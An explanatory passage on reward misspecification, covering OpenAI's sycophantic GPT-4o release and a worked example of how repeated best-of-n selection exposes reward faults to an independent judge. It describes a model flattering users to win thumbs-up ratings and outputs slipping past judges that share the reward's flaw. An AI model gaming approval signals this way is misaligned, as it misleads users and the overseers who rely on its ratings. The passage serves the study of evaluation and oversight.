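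The user trial of the new model relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that training had rewarded, so an answer that won approval through flattery would score well on both. The standard evaluations failed because they left out a kind of behavior that OpenAI's own guidelines discourage, a flaw that Brogden and Taylor call deficiency.

The expert testers were the most independent check, and they came closest to finding the fault. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behavior block a release even when user trials look good. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

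This is the company's own early assessment of a single release. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the new reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings and how much from the other changes.

### When repeated selection exposes a fault

Repeated selection makes a fault in the reward more common in the model's outputs, and so easier for an independent judge to find. In the earlier example, the reward was wrong only about the top thousandth of outputs. If an outside judge checked 100 of the outputs kept after one round of best-of-4, it would have a 33 percent chance of seeing at least one output from that top thousandth. The chance would rise to 80 percent after two rounds and 99.8 percent after three. A judge with the same fault as the reward would approve those outputs every time, and the average score it gave would keep rising.

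Whether more rounds hide or expose a fault therefore depends mainly on whether a judge without that fault checks the latest outputs. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the large reward model checked them in every round, and the small one improved. Self-grading and majority voting have no such check, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones the model can't detect.

An outside judge also has to be able to recognize the fault. Users who enjoy flattery may approve of a sycophantic answer, and a program that checks only final answers will pass bad reasoning in every round. More labels of the same kind would not help in either case. The developer would need a different measure, such as a test for sycophancy or a reader who checks the reasoning.
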